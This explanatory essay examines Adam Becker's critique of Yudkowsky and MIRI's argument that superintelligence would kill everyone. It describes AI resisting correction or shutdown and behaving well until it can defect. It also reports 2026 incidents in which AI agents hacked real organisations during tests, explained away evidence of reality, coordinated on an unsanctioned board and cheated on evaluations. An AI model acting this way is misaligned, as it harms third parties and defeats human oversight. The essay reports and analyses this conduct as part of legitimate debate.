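# Adam Becker's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and rationalist arguments for AI doom

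## Who are Becker and Yudkowsky, and what does the book say about Yudkowsky?

*More Everything Forever* is a book by the American science journalist Adam Becker about the futures that Silicon Valley's leaders say they are building. Basic Books published it on 22 April 2025. It begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence who has argued for some twenty years that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Becker thinks this warning and the hopes of paradise that usually accompany it have no good science behind them and come close to religion. Yudkowsky and many of his readers think the warning follows from how engineers build AI and from what any sufficiently capable machine with a goal would do.

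Becker has a doctorate in cosmology. He said in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he began it knowing he would probably not stay in academia. He went into science journalism instead. His earlier book, *What Is Real?*, is about the meaning of quantum physics.

The new book criticizes many people besides Yudkowsky. They include Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others who look forward to trillions of people living in space, more or less immortal, served by superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks). Part of Becker's case is based on physics. He told Hendrix that if energy use keeps growing at 3% a year, people will be using all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the whole output of the sun about a thousand years later, so growth has to end. Much of his case is political,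 and he objects to letting billionaires set the terms on which everyone else discusses the future. The book is about the idea of AI and where that idea came from. The political scientist Henry Farrell admires it, but he points out in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) that it has little to say about AI as a working technology.

### Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong

A good part of the idea came from Yudkowsky. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school for good after eighth grade because of chronic health problems, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025. He read science fiction, taught himself computer science and met a group of futurists online called the Extropians. There he took up the idea of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and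 the future becomes radically different. He wanted to bring it about himself by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met Yudkowsky when Yudkowsky was a teenager, recalled that he seemed to believe nobody else alive was clever enough to do it.

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its own history, MIRI describes its original purpose as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that making such an AI share human values would be a problem, and the institute had turned most of its research to it. Researchers now call this problem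 alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The forum LessWrong grew out of these posts, and the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning and much concerned with AI risk, formed around it. Their favourite tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. Yudkowsky also attracted readers with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of some 660,000 words. The Times reporter, in the profile that DT Next reprinted, says he still regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who chose their careers after reading it.

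Yudkowsky also influenced those companies more directly, though he wants them shut down. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its first major backer. Google bought the company in 2014. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky's ideas had inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and has suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

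From 2013 to 2018 Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that this work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity", saying that humanity was not going to solve the problem and that he would help people accept this. Some readers took the announcement for an April Fools' joke. After ChatGPT brought the subject to a mass audience, MIRI moved much of its effort from research to warning the public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

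### The doom argument

The title of that book states its thesis, except for one condition. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence with techniques and an understanding of AI at all like today's. MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute wrote independently of the book and put on its website in February 2025, sets out the reasoning step by step.

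It starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to better than any human player in three days, without studying human games. MIRI sees no reason science or engineering should be different. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because a wider birth canal would have hindered walking upright. Engineers, however, can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also expects AI to help redesign AI, in an accelerating loop.

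MIRI next claims that a superintelligence would have goals. By this it means only that the system would keep changing the world to reach a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it had anything like human desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this on a chessboard. If an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and nothing the opponent does will make it go easy. MIRI argues that solving hard problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal in this sense, so companies that want AI to carry out long projects are asking for goal-directed AI, even if they don't think of it that way.

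Yudkowsky argues that very different final goals lead to much the same intermediate steps, which he calls instrumental convergence. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, because a machine achieves very little when it is off. Keeping the goal unchanged helps too, since a machine with a new goal will stop working towards the old one. More resources and more control nearly always help. A capable system would therefore tend to resist correction, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because correction would get in the way of its goal.

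This would do no harm if the goals were good ones, but engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. The 2025 book, quoted in a Lawfare review, describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right. MIRI distinguishes two ways for this to go wrong. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more basic because training rewards behaviour and nobody can yet check what has formed inside the system.

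MIRI's main evidence for inner misalignment is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people for a single result, the spread of their genes, but people ended up with a jumble of desires that used to go along with that result. One was a taste for sugar and fat, which stopped serving its purpose once people could manufacture junk food. MIRI expects AI training to produce similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which would diverge from it as the system grew more capable. It grants that deep learning, the present method of training AI, is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the two are alike in the way that matters, because both settle first on simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on those.

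MIRI argues that testing the system and fixing it isn't a reliable safeguard, because you learn little from testing a system that knows it is being tested. Watching how a candidate for high office uses power in a board game won't show you what he would do with an army. A superintelligence with bad goals would have every reason to behave well until it could safely stop. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in this case the first serious failure might kill everyone.

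None of this requires malice. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits (he calls this orthogonality), so a machine does not become kinder or crueller as it becomes cleverer. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs metal and energy, it works out that people might switch it off, and human bodies are raw material, so it destroys humanity in the course of doing its job. In MIRI's slogan, you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The document compares the outcome to a construction site, where builders destroy the crabgrass without hating it.

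Yudkowsky says that the paperclip story rests on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas, and it does differ from MIRI's argument about where the AI's goal comes from. In the popular version, the AI does exactly what it was told, and the mistake is in the order. MIRI thinks engineers are far from being able to give a superintelligence an order it would reliably carry out. It fears a machine that would pursue a goal nobody chose or could have guessed beforehand, much as nobody could have guessed from natural selection that humans would enjoy slapstick comedy.

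The argument also depends on the machine being able to defeat humanity. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than other people, so that they do nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that such a nation could not develop technology ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but still expects the nation's advantage to be about as decisive as a modern army's over an eleventh-century one.

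MIRI's proposed remedy is a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the specialised chips, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance how to shut it down. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, made a similar call for an indefinite halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Without such a response, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90%. Yudkowsky once told the Times reporter 99.5%, but he has since lost patience with such estimates and tells people to stop making up numbers.

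### Becker's account of Yudkowsky

Becker introduces Yudkowsky by describing what Yudkowsky hopes for, rather than by presenting this argument. In the passages that Farrell quotes, Yudkowsky hopes for perfect health and immortality, and thinks that anyone whose idea of the future falls short of "mansions with robotic servants for everyone" is not being ambitious enough. He believes a "glorious transhumanist future" awaits humanity if it gets AI right, and extinction if it doesn't. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits.)

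The pairing explains why Yudkowsky is a useful starting point for a book about billionaires, although he is not one and wants their companies to stop. He shares most of his premises with people who predict an AI paradise. Both expect superintelligence to arrive and determine humanity's fate, but they disagree about how likely it is to go well. Becker calls their common belief an ideology of technological salvation and sums it up as "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." Farrell notes that Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had worked out their versions of the story long before anyone built a system like ChatGPT.

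Becker takes all of this as sincere rather than as a sales pitch. When asked what people need to understand about Silicon Valley's leaders, he told Hendrix, "They're true believers," and he seems to see Yudkowsky the same way. His review of the 2025 book for The Atlantic, which Karpf calls scathing in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, was titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", and a useful idiot is someone who serves other people's interests in good faith.

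Becker told Hendrix that AGI and superintelligence are so badly defined that forecasts about them mean little, and that general intelligence may not be a real thing. He said no science supports the expectation that AI will improve itself into a Singularity. In his view, the belief works like a religious faith, giving its holders a sense of meaning, moral absolution and a promise of escape from death. He traced it to eugenics, the Christian millenarianism of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and misread science fiction. He also argued that it persuades rich people that their interests match humanity's, and that it draws attention away from political problems such as climate change, inequality and nuclear war, which more intelligence would not solve.

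Becker aimed most of these remarks at people who want to build AI faster, so they do not all apply equally to Yudkowsky. The objection about definitions applies to him directly. If "superintelligence" does not describe anything that could exist, the doom argument fails at its first step, and the question of what goals the machine would have does not arise.

Becker's claims in the book about what AI cannot do describe the systems of autumn 2024. He handed in the final edits two or three days before the American presidential election of 5 November 2024, and afterwards changed only a word or two, for instance to record JD Vance's election as vice president. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the model that MIRI cites as planning further ahead and acting more persistently than its predecessors, was then less than two months old. *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did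 not yet exist, so the book replies to earlier statements of Yudkowsky's case. Becker's points about definitions and politics depend much less on when he wrote them.

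## Does Becker show that superintelligence is a confused idea?

In the last chapter of his book, Becker describes a dinner with people who work on AI in Silicon Valley. He told Benjamin Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that everyone was talking about how long it would take to reach AGI and nobody had a definition of it. He didn't tell the guests that their quest was foolish, because he didn't think it was. He thinks it is worthwhile to find out "what kind of machine, if any," could do everything people do, and he admires the work of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies the question. But he thinks the people in his book have a naive idea of intelligence that won't help them reach their goal.

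The lack of a definition matters most for forecasts. If one guest means a program that can do an office job and another means a machine that could replace a university, they can give dates ten years apart without disagreeing. Yudkowsky's argument depends much less on a date. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. This doesn't specify how much is substantial or how to measure it, but many useful words have no exact threshold. Nobody can say exactly how much money makes a person rich, but Jeff Bezos is rich. Likewise, a machine that outdid every human scientist, general and salesman would be superintelligent by anyone's definition. The idea could still be empty if there is no general ability that a machine could have more of.

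### One ability or many

Becker illustrates this point with string theorists. He told Riley that Peter Thiel once argued that humanity would gain if someone made physicists work on AI or longevity instead. Becker sees no reason to think a world-class string theorist would be a good longevity researcher, even after retraining. "That's not how intelligence works," he said. Riley agreed, adding that cognitive scientists have found that knowledge is fairly specific to its field, so you can't infer anything about a chess grandmaster's other skills from their skill at chess.

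This claim goes too far when applied to people. Francis Crick trained as a physicist before he worked on DNA, and psychologists have known for about a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a common factor they call *g*. But *g* describes how human test scores vary together, and it doesn't follow that a machine has a single general ability that engineers can increase.

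David Wood, a futurist who campaigns on AI safety, thinks the danger depends on whether a machine gets good at observing, predicting, planning interventions and learning from the results, and doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, imagines a group of prehistoric chimpanzees reassuring one another. Each of them can beat humans at something, and no single quantity "h" accounts for all the ways humans supposedly do better, so they wrongly conclude that chimpanzees will stay in control of their own future.

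The analogy counts against the objection about *g*. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees through a mixture of abilities, even though nobody could measure that mixture on one scale. But the analogy can't show that AI will acquire such a mixture, because Wood gives the humans in his story their advantage from the start. MIRI does not assume a single scale either. It expects weak AIs to combine subhuman and superhuman skills in strange ways, and advises readers against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI.

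The string theorist is also a poor analogy for machines. She has only one working life, so studying string theory leaves her less time for cell biology. A company trains one language model on both subjects and can then run thousands of copies. Such a model could be an expert in many fields even if nothing it learned in one helped it in another.

### Brains and text

Wood also attributes to Becker the argument that superintelligence would require completely understanding the human brain and copying it in minute detail. Scientists are a long way from doing either. Individual neurons seem to do significant computing of their own, other kinds of brain cell contribute to intelligence, and brain scanning has made little progress in recent years. Wood replies that modern AI gets its abilities through training, so engineers can build something dangerous without understanding or copying the brain.

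This is Wood's paraphrase, and what Becker told Riley is more cautious. Becker asked what kind of machine might match people, which left open whether it would have to resemble a brain. The brain's complexity is a serious objection to Ray Kurzweil, who expects engineers to reverse-engineer the brain and people to upload their minds to computers, but a weak one to Yudkowsky, who fears systems that are produced by training and that nobody understands. AlphaGo Zero's artificial neurons were much simpler than real ones, yet it became far stronger at Go than any human player. At most, the brain's complexity suggests that matching all its abilities could take more computing power than some forecasters have assumed.

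Becker also told Riley that the naive idea of intelligence has led only to "automatic text that reinscribes all of the same biases" that humans have. That was a recognisable description of a chatbot in 2024. But computer programs are also text, and companies have since built agents. In these systems, a language model writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), date the rise of agents to 2025, when they became able to automate software tasks that take hours. Calling the models' output text is therefore no longer much of a guide to what they can do, though they may still reproduce human biases.

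### From Go to the Riemann hypothesis

MIRI's best evidence that human ability is not an upper limit for AI comes from narrow cases such as AlphaGo Zero. From these it generalises that AI "vastly outstrips" any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. When MIRI posted its argument on LessWrong in August 2025, a commenter objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and even recognising a dog in a picture. Go fits the pattern only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals. A defender of MIRI conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and suggested a milder claim, that once AIs can compete with professionals at a task, people usually stop being able to compete within a few years.

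Go is also unusually well suited to machine learning. Programmers know all the rules, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. A machine can't practise diplomacy or drug development that way.

AI results from 2026 test both Becker's and MIRI's claims on harder material. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the strongest models now find it too easy for their scores to distinguish them.

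In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not simply have memorised the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

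On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

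Human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so MIRI seems right, at least in mathematics, that machine ability doesn't stop at the level of the best people. But the milder version of its claim fits the history better than the original, because language models were poor at mathematics for years before they were good at it. In 2025 the LessWrong commenter could still offer mathematics as a counterexample.

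The results also weaken Becker's string theorist example. One model did the work of specialists in mathematics and in theoretical physics without retraining in between. The two fields are closely related, so this is only modest evidence of breadth. In all three cases, someone else had chosen the question, and it had a definite answer that others could check, which is also part of what made Go convenient. A machine that was going to take control from humanity would also need to decide what to work on, persuade people, and run large projects without being told whether its answers were right. A physics test doesn't measure those abilities or show what the machine would be trying to do.

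### Would a very intelligent machine want to do harm?

Becker also doubts that a very intelligent machine would pursue a destructive goal. In Wood's paraphrase, he argues that an AI able to examine its own thinking would surely be kinder. But when he spoke to Riley about predictions of data centres full of Einsteins, he asked, "why are they gonna work for you?" An owner who threatened to switch them off, he said, would be keeping slaves. He was criticising people who look forward to such machines, but his question makes sense only if very intelligent machines might not want what their owners want. Yudkowsky's worry starts from the same possibility.

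Yudkowsky replies that intelligence and goals are separate. Wood points out that clever people who can analyse their own thoughts are not always kind, and some are psychopaths. MIRI adds that an AI could answer an ethics test exactly as its developers wished without sharing the values in the answers. It compares training an AI to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain actions with the whip, but doesn't come to care whether you live.

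Reflection can change a person's aims, but it draws on what the person already cares about. Someone who gives up a cruel ambition on reflection usually does so because he also cares about other people, and a machine that cared only about its goal would have no such reason to drop it. This answers Becker's doubt as Wood reports it, but it shows only that a destructive superintelligence is possible, while MIRI says it is likely. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they may pick up some human concerns along with their abilities.

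MIRI and its critics disagree about how much researchers can learn from the behavior of present models. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant compared building superintelligence to raising a dragon in a city. Whatever the owners learn from the baby dragon has to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. A critic replied that anyone making this argument has to say which difference between the two situations would make the safety measures fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic granted that there is an obvious candidate if the AI is already working against its makers, since it would then misbehave only when it expected to succeed.

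Some evidence about this came from accidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, days after OpenAI had made a similar disclosure, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth case. The company had given Claude models cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a piece of secret data, and had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

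Anthropic faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and for recklessness, because they were willing to do harm to finish the exercise. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers then re-ran the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not much change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, although in most re-runs it carried on.

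The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to conceal anything. These models did harm without a destructive goal, so a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything terrible. Mythos 5 even looked for money to pay for something it needed along the way, the kind of intermediate step Yudkowsky predicts. The cases fit his picture less well in other ways. MIRI expects a superintelligence with bad goals to behave well until it can safely stop doing so, but these models left their actions in plain view and sometimes tried to abandon the task. Anthropic had also asked them to carry out an attack, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards off, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer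 models did so about 30% of the time.

The finding about concealment covers only those four cases. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. The Record reported that the institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" but accepted that its own test design had partly made them possible.

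OpenAI's agents did coordinate. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of them working together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main goal seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the evaluation. That goal isn't destructive, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a destructive goal, and it concerns machines far more capable than these agents.

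## Does Becker show that AI cannot rapidly improve itself?

Yudkowsky has long expected AI to do much of the work of getting from systems like these to superintelligence. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI helps design better AI, which then designs even better AI. The extreme case is a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days to months, too quickly for people to respond. Becker thinks this is fantasy. In a passage from his book quoted in Making New Worlds' *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, he writes that there is "little scientific basis for the idea of a Singularity". One of his main reasons is that rapid growth always ends. That is true, but AI could become dangerous before its growth ends.

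### From Good to Yudkowsky

The British statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people could. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

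Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" and gave the event a date. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager, and in 1996 he wrote his own essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which included a simple calculation. He assumed that human research doubles computer speed every two years, and that AIs running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which computer speed would be infinite.

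No real computer could do this, and the calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* dropped that assumption. It asked how much additional intelligence you get to invest in the next round if you invest some in improving a mind. Yudkowsky looked for clues in chess programs, Moore's law and human evolution. He thought human evolution favoured his side, since the step from ape to human brains added a great deal of ability without requiring an enormous brain. But he presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and asked people on each side to write down the returns curve they believed in and say what evidence would rule it out.

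### What follows if growth must end

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Wood, Becker spends many pages on how trends like this one slow down or stop, and concludes that AI superintelligence is imaginary. He is right about chips, whose parts can't shrink below the size of atoms. The trend also became much harder to sustain long before it reached that limit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling chip density takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is better evidence for Becker than the size of atoms, because it bears directly on the returns in Yudkowsky's paper. If the same happens in AI research, each improvement will take more thought than the last.

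Becker's energy example is about the outer limits of growth. Growth of 3% a year for a thousand years multiplies a quantity by about 7 trillion (1.03 to the power 1,000). People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, and the sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so at 3% a year they would be using all of the sun's output in a little over a thousand years. The timetable Becker gave Hendrix is slightly longer. Becker is right that growth has to end, which is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep an economy growing for ever by moving it into space.

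It is a poor reply to Yudkowsky, whose argument doesn't require growth to be endless or to last a thousand years. On the same figures, energy use could grow several thousandfold before it equalled the sunlight reaching the Earth. Making New Worlds, whose review of Becker is very favourable, lists pandemics among the exponential trends that must end. But a pandemic can do great harm before it ends. The Black Death killed something like a third of the people in Europe.

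Becker would need to show that the gains from self-improvement shrink fast enough to stop AI from becoming dangerous. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI researchers achieve a first gain of 10 units, and that each gain brings a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. For any *k* below 1, the total approaches 10 divided by (1 − *k*), which is 20 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. If AI became dangerous at 50 units, growth would level off before that point with a *k* of 0.5 but pass it with a *k* of 0.9.

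In practice *k* would change, probably falling as researchers used up the easy ideas. If it starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.2 each round, the process looks explosive at first, but the gains peak in the fourth round and then fade out, adding up to about 108. The running total follows the S-shaped curve that critics of exponential forecasts often draw, and it still ends at more than ten times the first gain.

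The example doesn't specify how long a round takes, so it can't show whether takeoff would be fast. With *k* at 0.9, the total takes 22 rounds to reach 90 units. That would be 22 years if each round of designing, building and testing a new model took a year, or about five months if each took a week. A fast takeoff therefore requires both good returns and short rounds. Becker could rebut it by showing that the returns are poor or that experiments can't be sped up, but "exponentials end" shows neither.

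Wood similarly objects that the precise shape of the curve matters less than whether progress can reach the point where AIs design better AIs. He lists ways to get there without Moore's law, including specialised chips, larger networks of chips, artificially generated training data and new model designs. These are good reasons to think that AI can go on improving after chips stop shrinking. But Wood goes too far in calling AI-designed AI "the tipping point", because when *k* is 0.5, AI is already improving AI, yet the process soon fades.

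### Newport's objection

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a different argument against the idea in September 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it will take many more key innovations. He thinks making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The companies say their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls that a "warmed-over version" of something futurists have been saying since the 1960s, and a way of avoiding the technical details.

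The idea's age doesn't prove it wrong, since people discussed flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. Newport's other point is better. Someone who says AI will make the inventions its makers can't is promising a result without describing how to get it, and could defend almost any forecast the same way. But the promise is partly testable, because researchers can check whether models make discoveries and speed up AI research. Newport asserts that several innovations are missing without saying what they are. The essay appeared two months before Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which showed that a language model could make a discovery that people had tried and failed to make, though in a field where a computer can check every step.

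### Automated work and faster progress

Becker had very little evidence of either kind to consider in November 2024. Much more was available by autumn 2026, but the figures are easy to misread because they measure different things.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that distinguishes leading a piece of work from collaborating on it or doing it with no human involvement. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic explained in a September 2026 post that it based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the rise is too large to be mostly rating error.

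The share of research work that AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. KSL reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents, because researchers still have to decide what is worth trying, wait for training runs and work out what the results mean. If coding takes half of a project and waiting for experiments takes the other half, a machine that writes all the code instantly will only double the project's speed.

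METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure the gain in speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains, the main evidence was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

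Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Taken literally, the 80% estimate means that without the additional assistance Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. Outsiders can't check this estimate because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

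These findings make it hard to argue that AI can't speed up its own development, but they don't show an explosion. If AI assistance doubled the pace of development once and the pace then stayed there, progress would not be feeding on itself. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is not a forecast that it will happen.

Researchers disagree widely about how much a given gain in productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It offers a guess that progress would double if staff did their work about five times as fast, cites another model that implies about eight times, and suggests that forty times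 would far more than double progress. Yudkowsky asked for estimates of such returns in 2013, and these are still mostly guesses.

Faster AI progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. At that time, models were doing little AI research. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Progress seemed to jump again in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a feedback loop at Anthropic as one possible cause but doubted it. He noted that the company's new model cost about five times as much to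 use, which suggested that it was simply much larger.

### If takeoff is slow

Someone can reject fast takeoff and still fear superintelligence, as Clara Collier does. Collier, who calls herself a rationalist, edits the magazine *Asterisk*. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on fast takeoff throughout the book but give it only two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

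The assumption matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one try. If superintelligence arrives suddenly and is nothing like earlier systems, studying those systems won't help much. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, researchers can study each generation and correct mistakes before the next. Collier points out that many people who worry about AI expect something of this kind, with several competing systems becoming more capable and more power-seeking over years. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy depends on the assumption too. They want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and such a low limit makes sense mainly if an AI could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware.

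Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. He is partly right, because even gradual progress would lead to a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried. But engineers who had already watched many slightly weaker systems would know more about that one than if it came after a large jump in ability. Gradual progress therefore makes a probability of doom above 90% much harder to defend.

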